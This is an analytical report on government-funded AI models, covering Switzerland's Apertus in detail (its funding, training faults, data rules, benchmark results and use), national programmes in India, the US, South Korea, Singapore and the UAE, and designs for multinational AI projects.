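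**The weapons laboratories** show that a government can pay for advanced technical work for decades. The $19 billion, which also covers factories, is not far below the $23–28 billion a year that a frontier AI programme would need. Contractors run the laboratories, an arrangement that could also free a public AI developer from civil service pay. The University of California ran Los Alamos from the start, and a partnership that includes the university has run it since 2018. The government can also replace an operator. It let the previous operator's contract end after a waste drum that Los Alamos staff had packed with the wrong absorbent burst underground in 2014.

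Security was worse than the laboratories' reputation suggests. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos whom British and American officials had cleared, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. A spy who leaked AI weights would be handing over the finished product, which the recipient could use the same day.

The nuclear weapons laboratories have a recruiting advantage that no public AI developer shares, because a physicist who wants to design nuclear weapons in the United States has to work for the government's programme. An AI researcher can go to Anthropic and earn several times as much. The government could gain the same hold over AI researchers only by taking over the private AI laboratories or shutting them down.

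## What does Switzerland's Apertus show?

Apertus is the best-documented public model, because its makers published the data recipe, the code and an unusually frank account of what went wrong during training. Switzerland built it in about eight months on a supercomputer shared by scientists in many fields. Apertus is a good test of what public institutions can do with a modest budget, but it doesn't show what they could do with a large one.

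### Who paid, who decided and who did the work

Three public bodies make Apertus: the federal universities EPFL, in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which runs the Alps supercomputer. In the version 1.0 technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) credit a CSCS grant of time on Alps. Other scientists would have used that time if Apertus had not. The telecoms company Swisscom is a "strategic partner", according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*.

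Two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead the project with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich (CSCS, 2026). The scientists chose the data and the training recipe. They also wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles on how the model should behave, which draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. On average, 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each article. The survey is a weak check because hardly anyone objects to "clear, accurate, and useful responses", and the respondents could not change the text.

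To apply the charter, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score from 1 to 9 how well Apertus's answers on contested subjects reflected Swiss values. In version 1.5, only the smaller of the two models went through the training stage devoted to the charter.

The first version had a core team of 17, supported by dozens of contributors and the centre's engineers. Nvidia and HPE, the American companies that made the chips and the machine, helped fix faults. Only 6 of the 17 were still on the core team for version 1.5. Such turnover is probably normal at universities, where doctoral students graduate and leave, but it makes it hard to build the lasting expertise that supporters of public AI want.

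### Training on a shared machine

Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025. The team first trained the 70-billion-parameter model for roughly three months, on 2,048 chips and later 4,096, and then finished the 8-billion-parameter model. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, about 80 per cent of its speed in a 32-chip run.

At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million chip-hours, close to the 6 million the team reports for the main run. But the 6 million leaves out failures, downtime and a slow start. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that raises the cost from $12 million to nearly $18 million.

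Coles and colleagues describe what went wrong:

| Problem | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Speed varied from run to run | Other scientists' jobs competed for the same disks | Moved the 63 terabytes of training data to faster flash storage |
| Chips waited for one another | Small control messages got stuck behind bulk data on the network | Changed the network software to send them in a separate class of traffic |
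| Machines crashed during long runs | A bug in the Linux operating system | Worked around it in Nvidia's driver |
| Chips ran out of memory | The system kept copies of files in the chips' own memory | Cleared the copies before each job and rejected machines with less than 90 per cent of chip memory free |
| Jobs crashed at the start | A fault in Nvidia's software for preparing code to run on its chips | Installed a newer version |

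Linux developers had patched the crash bug in 2022, but the newest version of Linux that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. The team saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps, so a crash erased only the work since the last copy.

To save time, the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which made training 26 per cent faster. But after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to 16-bit. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and at times other projects had priority on the machine. When a deadline approached, CSCS could move chips from other users to Apertus. A government can do this only if it has a large machine and the other scientists using it are willing to wait.

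### The data rules and what they cost

A website can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages automated programs may collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version from when a page was collected. The Apertus team instead applied the versions from January 2025, checking the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that point, the team removed all the text collected from it since 2013. The filtering reduced the English tokens by about 8 per cent and the tokens in other languages by about 4 per cent.

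Internet providers mistook a large number of requests from CSCS for an attack and could have blocked the whole centre. CSCS had sent some of these requests to check robots.txt files, in which website owners state what crawlers may access, so that it could respect their wishes.

The rule is still looser than the Common Pile's, since Apertus could be trained on any page in its sources whose owner hadn't objected. To keep the model from reproducing its training text, the team left about 2 per cent of tokens out of the error calculation, so that the model was never trained to predict every token in a passage. The team then planted passages from old books in the training data, some 128 times, and the finished models almost never reproduced them. The exceptions were mostly famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays. The web has many slightly different copies of these, so tokens left out of the calculation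 in one copy were still included in another.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured how a related rule affected performance. They excluded from post-training any material whose licence restricted commercial use or redistribution, and compared partly trained models with and without this filter on 13 tests. The published scores average 46.6 per cent without the filter and 43.5 per cent with it, a relative fall of nearly 7 per cent, though the team's own summary gives 5.8 per cent. All of the loss came from two ways of scoring MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The average on the other 11 tests hardly changed. So the filter seems to have slightly reduced the model's knowledge, or perhaps its skill at presenting answers in the expected form, but not its general ability.

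EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the Swiss summary a C for transparency. The summary got full marks for public datasets but almost none for web crawling, because it mentioned crawlers without describing their use. This omission matters less than it would for a company, since anyone can download Apertus's datasets.

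The team has less control over what happens after release. On the model's information page, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promises new weights at least twice a year to take account of requests to delete personal data. It advises users to download each update but can't make them do so.

### How good are the models?

The table compares the larger version 1.0 model with two open-weight models of similar size and OLMo 2, a smaller fully open model. All scores are percentages from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

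| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | OLMo 2 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| Common sense, 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
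| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |

Llama and Qwen were clearly better than Apertus, even though both date from 2024. OLMo 2, which is also fully open, beat Apertus in English knowledge, mathematics and following instructions at less than half the size, so full openness can't explain the whole gap. An American model did best even on questions about Switzerland. A government that wants a model to know its country may get more from a capable foreign model than from a weaker one of its own.

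Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers, is an exception. The team assembled about 46,000 training examples covering its six main written forms. When translating from standard Romansh into German, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

The tight schedule probably made the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, worse than it could have been. The team had no time to find the best learning rate, which sets how far each step of training adjusts the weights, and suspects it set the rate too low. The larger model was only modestly better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

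For version 1.5, the team trained the existing models further. The larger one got 2 trillion more tokens, which took about an eighth of the computation used in the original training run. Both models can now take in images and sound, handle documents four times as long and, if the user wants, reason before they answer. *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report, finds that this reasoning raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The smaller model also follows instructions better than every model in the comparison, including open-weight ones. But the report acknowledges that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, sees the same gap in tasks that require a model to carry out several steps by itself.

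### A field test in Zurich

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city. The chatbot searches the city's website for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. There are two versions, one using Apertus and the other an OpenAI model. Liip scores the answers automatically from 1 to 6 and counts anything above 3 as good.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Answers | Good | Faithfulness to the sources (0–1) |
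|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | January–June | 1,466 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 25 July–14 August | 287 | 59% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | January–June | 3,935 | 70% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31 July–14 August | 216 | 87% | 0.84 |

Version 1.5 was a big improvement but still did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a budget model that OpenAI released in July 2024. On 20 questions that Liip put to both current systems, Luna won six, Apertus won two, and 12 were ties.

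Some of the difference comes from the software around the models. The Apertus version uses a weaker search tool, which failed to find the name of Zurich's new mayor, so Apertus declined to answer. Apertus got full marks when asked in German how old the city is, but only 2 out of 6 when asked in English, probably because the search tool had trouble matching an English question with German pages.

Apertus also received half as much source text per question, because it costs Liip about four times as much per token as Luna. This price gap weakens the case for using a public model as a price benchmark, especially since Luna gave better answers despite being the smallest model in its family. OpenAI may be selling Luna below cost, and it can spread its costs over far more customers, but a city would need to care a lot about data control to choose Apertus for this job. Liip's head of generative AI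 projects told Swissinfo that the company had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

### One year of use

By then, Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use because software often fetches the same model repeatedly. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

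The most convincing use of Apertus is in the canton of Ticino. Its migration office needs accurate translations of personal documents in many languages without sending them to a commercial provider, so the canton runs its own translation service on Apertus. Artificialy, which often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages, says the office's needs match the model's strengths almost perfectly. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

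AI Singapore built one version of its SEA-LION models on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers there wanted to know exactly what data a model had learned from. He also thinks fully open models are less capable because they can't use some data.

The Swiss team wants to learn more from its scattered users. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Proton, whose assistant Lumo will pass on feedback that users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

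Federico Magnolfi, also of Artificialy, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His company builds products on Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap. Lavrovsky replies that nobody designed Apertus to rival ChatGPT, and Schlag says it is "not about competing with frontier models". That is a fair answer to the users who tried the first version as a chatbot and called it "unusable". But the team wrote in its October report that Apertus exists to close the gap between fully open and open-weight models, and it has not yet closed that gap. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, by which time the open-weight models will have improved too.

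### How far the Swiss result carries

The Competitive Enterprise Institute predicted that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. That was more or less true of Apertus as a general assistant but not as a translator, and Ticino's migration office doesn't need the newest model. Public institutions can evidently train a useful model from scratch, follow stricter data rules than most companies do, and improve the model within a year.

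It is much less clear that they could do the same at the frontier. The Apertus run took up to 38 per cent of Alps's main chips, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people dispute how much public computing the project should get. Faults also become more common as runs get larger, and a frontier run would need at least 100,000 chips. Coles and colleagues found a clash between programs in the post-training software that had a 0.6 per cent chance of occurring in a small job and a 78 per cent chance on 1,024 chips.

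Apertus also has not faced a serious political fight. The scientists have chosen the model's values with little interference, perhaps because few voters use it. If millions of people asked it how to vote in a referendum, politicians would take far more interest in the charter.

The release decision was easy too. The team tested version 1.0 by hand for help with weapons and disinformation, found nothing that justified a delay, and published the weights. It did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, because it left that to whoever deploys the model. This was reasonable for a model two years behind, but the Swiss have not yet had to decide whether to publish one that could build complete cyberattacks.

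## What have other governments built, and who controls the results?

Public universities built Apertus on a public supercomputer. Most other governments that pay for AI models leave more of the work to companies, and some leave nearly all of it. Sitaraman and Parek studied nine governments, counting the European Union as one, and found four approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main drawback |
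|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Government contracts with firms for computing, models or applications, or pays to develop start-ups | The US pilot of the National AI Research Resource, IndiaAI | Officials learn little and come to depend on suppliers |
| Networked collaboration | Government funds universities and research institutes, which largely run themselves | Canada, New York's Empire AI | Hard to reach a scale that rivals private firms |
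| State-corporate fusion | The state works through companies that it owns, funds or influences | China, the United Arab Emirates | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public option | Government creates and runs AI services alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI supercomputer, the Emirati model Falcon, the US model AuroraGPT | Needs large, steady spending and skilled staff |

ABCI is probably the clearest public option. A national research institute built it in 2018 and lets both universities and companies use it. As of 2025, groups applied online and bought computing points at ¥220 each, in blocks of 1,000, so the minimum purchase was about $1,400. They could also earn points by publishing their data.

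A country can combine approaches, for instance by renting computers from companies and training its own model on them. Sitaraman and Parek don't assign Britain, the EU or Singapore to any one approach, but by their definitions, the British and European research supercomputers look like networked collaborations. Singapore's SEA-LION models look like a public option, because a state-funded programme develops them and gives them away.

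The four approaches describe who does the work, which may not be who has the final say. Falcon and ABCI both count as public options because the state pays for them and runs them, but Japanese voters can replace their government and Emirati citizens can't. Two outsourced programmes can also differ a great deal if only one government attaches conditions to its money.

### Five national programmes

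| | Singapore: SEA-LION | South Korea: national foundation model project | India: IndiaAI Mission | UAE: Falcon | United States: federal programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | National Research Foundation | Science ministry and the companies | Government subsidises computing, investors fund the companies | Abu Dhabi government | Government, with help from AI companies |
| Who trains? | AI Singapore, starting from other developers' models | Teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage | Mostly start-ups, such as Sarvam | Technology Innovation Institute, a state body | National laboratories, universities and non-profits |
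| Who owns the weights? | AI Singapore, for its own versions | The companies | Mostly the companies | The institute | Whoever trains the model |
| Who sets the objectives? | AI Singapore, within the limits of the original model | The companies, with an eye on the ministry's scoring | The developers, once officials have picked their proposals | The state | Agencies for laboratory projects, grant holders for the rest |
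| Who may use the models? | Anyone | The public, on the companies' terms | The public, on the companies' terms | Anyone, under the institute's licence | Varies by project |
| How good are they? | Version 4 led open models under 200 billion parameters on a regional test | 31 to 37 on a general index, where an eliminated rival scored 47 | Official figures count models and computing hours, not scores | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 | OLMo 2 scored about 10 points below Llama 3.3 on general knowledge |

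The governments of India, South Korea and the United States pay for part of the work, but other organisations own most of the results. AI Singapore holds the weights of its own models but depends on companies for the base models it adapts. The Emirati state controls almost everything in its column.

### India pays for computing

Companies own most of the computers that India's government offers to developers. They bid to supply chips, then rent the machines to approved users at a discount for an initial 36 months. Ten companies had offered more than 18,000 chips by early 2025. The programme takes the cheapest bids first, and Sitaraman and Parek report concerns that this encourages suppliers to offer old chips.

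By July 2026 officials had picked 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The government had also approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, only about one and a half times what the main Apertus run used. The average project gets about 39,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $78,000 at $2 an hour. The company Chariot Artificial Intelligence developed the programme's latest model, Chariot-1, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

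The best-known recipient is Sarvam, a start-up whose models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trains them from scratch in India and aims to make local adaptation and deployment part of the product, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*. But Sarvam has also announced a service that will run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is legitimate to ask whether a company with preferential access to public computing should build a business on foreign models. But they blame the government more, for supporting a few chosen companies without building an industry around them.

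Sarvam's decision isn't necessarily bad for India, since nobody abroad can withdraw weights already on Indian machines. But the government had little say in it. The government may get a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in return for the computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, that would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The stake might earn taxpayers some money, but an ordinary shareholding of that size can't change what a company builds.

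India has got more from a smaller programme. It pays developers up to 10 million rupees, a little over $100,000, to solve problems that government agencies have identified. The developers keep the intellectual property but must let the government use the finished product for four years. The government gets no control over the next version. A similar condition on subsidised computing could require every recipient to give the state a copy of its model weights.

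BharatGen, one of the 20 proposals, also fits the Swiss pattern better. It is a group of public universities and research institutes, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, that develops models for Indian languages. Its developers work for public institutions, so the government doesn't need shares to keep their expertise in public hands.

### The United States supports researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot supports other people's research and doesn't train models itself. In late 2024, 16 of the 36 types of resource in its catalogue came from private firms, including cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. University teams that win an allocation choose their own research topics, but the companies decide what to donate. Critics say the arrangement strengthens the largest cloud companies by drawing researchers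 to their products.

NAIRR also serves only a narrow part of the public. In *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI*, Pascal and Sanders (2025) call it useful but point out that it isn't designed to run services such as driving licence renewals or help with benefits. Those services would need someone to operate a model for years after a research grant ended.

The government has more control in its own laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has been developing AuroraGPT, a research assistant trained on scientific data from Argonne and its partners. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. Officials choose the scientific problems, and the government owns the machines and much of the data. The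 department has also signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which still own their general models. Because the mission rests on an executive order, a later president could end it quickly.

Public money also goes to open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million in support to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. The foundation can hold the institute to the terms of the grant, but the institute trains the models and makes the technical decisions. Pascal and Sanders don't count the institute's earlier OLMo 2 as public AI, and the grant gives the public only a little more control. Still, other public bodies will be able to inspect and reuse everything the institute publishes, which they can't do with what a company learns from a subsidy if it keeps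 its work closed.

### South Korea holds a competition

South Korea began its national foundation model project in June 2025, a month after Sitaraman and Parek's study. It is a form of outsourced provision, but the government has far more influence than India's does because the companies have to keep qualifying for support:

1. The science ministry selects teams and provides them with computing.
2. Each team develops its own model.
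3. The ministry scores the models and eliminates the weakest team or teams.
4. The survivors get more computing and return for the next round.

The ministry started with five teams and had three left by August 2026. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. Each of the three gets six months of GPU time worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to a ministry briefing reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). That is about twice what it would cost to rent the chips for the main Apertus run.

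The August decision was controversial because the ministry dropped Motif Technologies, the start-up with the best test results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Upstage's scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry said it dropped Motif for doing worse on usability and practical application.

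The scoring system made this result possible. Tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The index supplied 25 of the 40 test points. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4 points. The best and worst user ratings were 5 points apart, enough to cancel out that lead.

A government can reasonably prefer a model that people can use to one that does well in tests. But outsiders can't check whether the ministry applied its rules fairly, because it refused to publish each team's scores, saying they could be misinterpreted and harm the companies. Motif asked for its detailed scores and the criteria. A public body that uses public money to choose between companies should publish both, and possible embarrassment to a company is a weak reason to withhold them.

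The ministry let members of the public rate the models. About 1,400 people applied to join a panel, officials drew 200 at random, and 185 took part. Their ratings counted for 10 points and didn't affect who was eliminated. The panel judged finished products and had no say in what the models were for, so it was closer to a consumer survey than to a citizens' assembly.

### Korea's moving target

Korea's sovereign model project originally aimed to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. None of the three remaining teams is close. Upstage, the best of them on the index, scored 79 per cent as much as Motif, which itself trails the world leader. The government now admits that Claude Mythos and other advances have changed the competition, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

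It has responded by planning a second programme, which will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state will buy equity, and participating companies must match its investment. Unlike lending chips, equity could give the state votes in the company that builds the model.

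Officials call this a frontier programme, but they want it to compete with leading Chinese open models, the best of which was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. That is more realistic than reaching the frontier. Even if its funding were fully matched, the programme would have $7 billion, about a quarter to a third of the estimated cost of one year at the frontier, and the money may have to last longer than a year. But $7 billion is roughly ten or more times the annual cost of a model a year behind the frontier.

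Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and public agencies would choose the better model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University worries about paying twice for the same datasets. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answers that the original programme will help industry and public services adopt AI, while the new one will deal with cyber threats and hard scientific problems.

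Bae's division makes sense, since a factory's requirements may stay the same for years while cyber defence has to keep up with attackers. Under it, the original programme should stop measuring itself against the world's best models. If a cheap version of the new model turned out to be good enough for factories too, Lee Seong-yeob would be right and the original programme would have little left to do.

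### Singapore builds on other developers' models

AI Singapore trains its models for a region that large companies have served poorly. It has used four starting points, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. This gives it modest independence, because it can switch suppliers when one falls behind.

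Adapting an existing model works well for languages. Alibaba trained the base model for one version of SEA-LION v4 on 36 trillion tokens. Further training added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 per cent as much. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave technical support while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. This version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages and culture. A version based on Gemma came fourth of 55 models and runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. AI Singapore helped create SEA-HELM, so a high rank shows that the models meet its own goals but is weaker evidence of general ability.

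The latest versions have given Alibaba more influence. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's information page for a May 2026 model, describes distillation from a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The smaller model learns to give each possible next token in a set of example conversations a probability similar to the one the larger model gives it. AI Singapore chooses the examples and languages, but because the smaller model learns to imitate Alibaba's, it may pick up any political slant in Alibaba's model.

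The page also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that AI Singapore didn't test it against prompts designed to defeat safeguards. AI Singapore leaves both jobs to developers and users, which is odd if safety is one reason for spending public money on a model. A large bank can probably do this work, but a small charity that wants a chatbot in Burmese is unlikely to have the staff.

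Building on other models is still probably the right choice for Singapore. Sitaraman and Parek attribute that choice to the country's small economy and workforce, and Singapore's models do well at the regional work they are meant for.

### The United Arab Emirates controls its own model

The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops Falcon, grew out of Abu Dhabi's government research council. The state therefore pays the developers, decides what they work on and owns the weights. The institute released its largest model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60 per cent of the computation used to train Apertus two years later. It performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test, so a state institute had come within about a year of the frontier. However,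 the institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud, so the project depended on an American company.

As the owner of Falcon-180B, the institute let businesses use the model free of charge but required them to get permission before offering it to others as a hosted service. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models. Sitaraman and Parek say Falcon serves Arabic speakers, whom the market might neglect, but the institute trained Falcon-180B mainly on English and other European languages. It released a dedicated Arabic version of Falcon only in May 2025.

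Other Emirati projects mix public and private interests even more. The chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company, is the national security adviser and a brother of the president. Mubadala, a state investment fund, owns part of the company. Members of the royal families can invest privately in AI projects while heading the agencies that regulate those projects. If G42 wins a government contract, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials chose it to benefit the public or its investors.

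Falcon's open weights let outsiders test and retrain it, but they give Emirati citizens no say in the institute's goals. China's government influences private AI firms through investment and regulation, and it is no more answerable to voters than the UAE's. Both governments could use their control to serve the public, but the public has no reliable way to make them do so.

### Would American states do better?

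Pascal and Sanders want American states to take the lead. They cite a 2023 Gallup survey in which 59 per cent of Americans trusted their state government and 67 per cent their local government, far more than trusted the federal government. States and cities also run many services, so officials would hear quickly if an AI system gave bad answers about benefits. The cost would be modest, because states could adapt open models and leave the most advanced research to companies. Pascal and Sanders compare the job to running a health insurance exchange rather than to trying to cure cancer.

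They also think states are more politically stable, since one party controls both the governorship and the legislature in most of them. That stability might protect a project from the political changes that threaten federal programmes, but it weakens the case for accountability, because a governor whose party wins every election has less to fear from voters who dislike the state's chatbot.

New York has the most money committed. Its Empire AI computing centre is at the University at Buffalo, where it has access to hydroelectric power. It started with $275 million from the state and $125 million from universities and private partners, and the governor later announced another $90 million. The total of $490 million would pay for the modest kind of public model, at $30 million to $70 million a year, for at least seven years. But Empire AI is for researchers at its member institutions, and they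 decide how to use it, so most New Yorkers will benefit only if the research leads to something useful.

California is at an earlier stage. Its proposal for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, first appeared in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The proposal returned in a new bill, which became law in September 2025. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the new bill as far less controversial. The following month, Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reported that the state had begun exploring a cluster for start-ups and non-profit researchers. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) argues that such a public option would be free of the profit motive and could put society's needs ahead of commercial interests. That may be true of the cluster, but the start-ups using it would still seek profit.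 Unless California attaches conditions to the use of the cluster, it could end up like India, helping to pay for models that it has no right to use.

Massachusetts comes closer to what Pascal and Sanders want. The state has authorised a $100 million investment in its AI Hub, which is meant to work on practical problems, improve public services and create jobs. States could also share costs, as they already do for power grids and water. A group of small states might adapt one open model to explain unemployment benefits, with each state adding its own rules and testing the answers against past cases.

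This would be a sensible experiment, because a failure in one state would do limited harm and the others could learn from it. It would need reliable funding, though. Nearly every state has to balance its budget each year, so a recession could force it to cut spending just as more people needed help with benefits.

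## Could several states build a model together?

A frontier programme would cost $23–28 billion a year, more than almost any government outside the United States and China would spend by itself. But if Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France and Britain split $25 billion a year in proportion to GDP, each would pay about 0.1 per cent of its GDP. Switzerland's share would be roughly $1 billion, about what it would pay to build a model by itself that is a year behind the frontier.

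The second reason for pooling is political. A government that controls a powerful model could use it against its opponents, and partners in a joint project would have a motive to object. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. It argues that each country would demand checks because it feared domination by the others. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is also safer than whichever one happens to be in charge. How much protection this gives depends on who votes, where the computers are and who holds the weights.

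### Three designs

Politicians and researchers often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Their proposals differ, so the first design in the table below applies CERN's own rules to AI. The second comes from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), and the third from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

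| | Research institute (CERN) | Industrial consortium (Airbus) | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European states; CERN has 25 | Two to four laboratories or companies at first, later ten or more countries, without the US or China | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states, plus companies |
| Funding | Governments, in proportion to national income | Government investment, advance orders and public computers, then sales | Governments and companies |
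| Voting | One vote per state | Left open, though managers make commercial decisions | The US decides after consulting the others |
| Computers | One shared site | Shared for pretraining, local for inference | In the US |
| Weights | Published | Each country's organisation owns its own version | Held by the project, perhaps also by licensed organisations in member countries |
| Users | Anyone | Customers in each country | Users in member countries |

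**The research institute** gives small members the most protection. At CERN, Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, as Slovenia does. CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. That suits physics, but an AI institute that had to publish its weights could not withhold a model capable of building cyberattacks. Funding is another problem. CERN's members together contribute about $1.5 billion a year, and a frontier programme would need more than fifteen times that. Belfield points out that CERN's members built up their spending one accelerator at a time, and governments building AI could do the same with computing clusters. But physicists can use an accelerator for decades, whereas a model falls behind within a year.

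Tan and colleagues think research consortia have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. This is a good objection to building a public assistant that competes with ChatGPT, but it matters much less for safety research, which has few paying customers.

**The industrial consortium** would work like this:

1. Each country picks an organisation to represent it, such as the company Mistral in France or the public research institute RIKEN in Japan.
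2. These organisations pretrain models together, share chips and staff, and sell access through one API.
3. Each organisation adapts the models to its own language and culture, and runs them in local data centres.

The original Airbus divided its work similarly. Britain made wings, Germany made fuselages, and national airlines bought the finished aircraft. The AI version would begin with existing open models, because Tan and colleagues don't think a $2 billion frontier model should be the first product. They estimate that ten people with 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000, could build a trial service in three months. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) says its team is already developing the idea with possible partners.

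A modest start makes sense because customers are harder to find than models. ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4 per cent even in France. Governments could be the first customers, as state-owned airlines were for Airbus. But the brief also predicts that a well-supported consortium would "immediately become a global contender" among frontier laboratories. That is very optimistic, because combining laboratories that each have few users doesn't create a large market for their joint model.

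The consortium would also give limited protection against abuse, because every country would own a copy of the model. A government could train its copy to favour the ruling party. Its partners might refuse to give it the next model, but they couldn't take back the current one.

**The allied partnership** would start with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model and then decide whether to pay for a larger one. If the project went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers would then have to join or make do with smaller models. Members might use the model through a central API, or the project might send the weights to licensed organisations under supervision, as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations.

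Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements, and the misuse ranking seems generous. The US government would make the final decisions, and its security agencies would guard the machines. An ally that objected could leave, but the computers it had helped to buy would stay in America.

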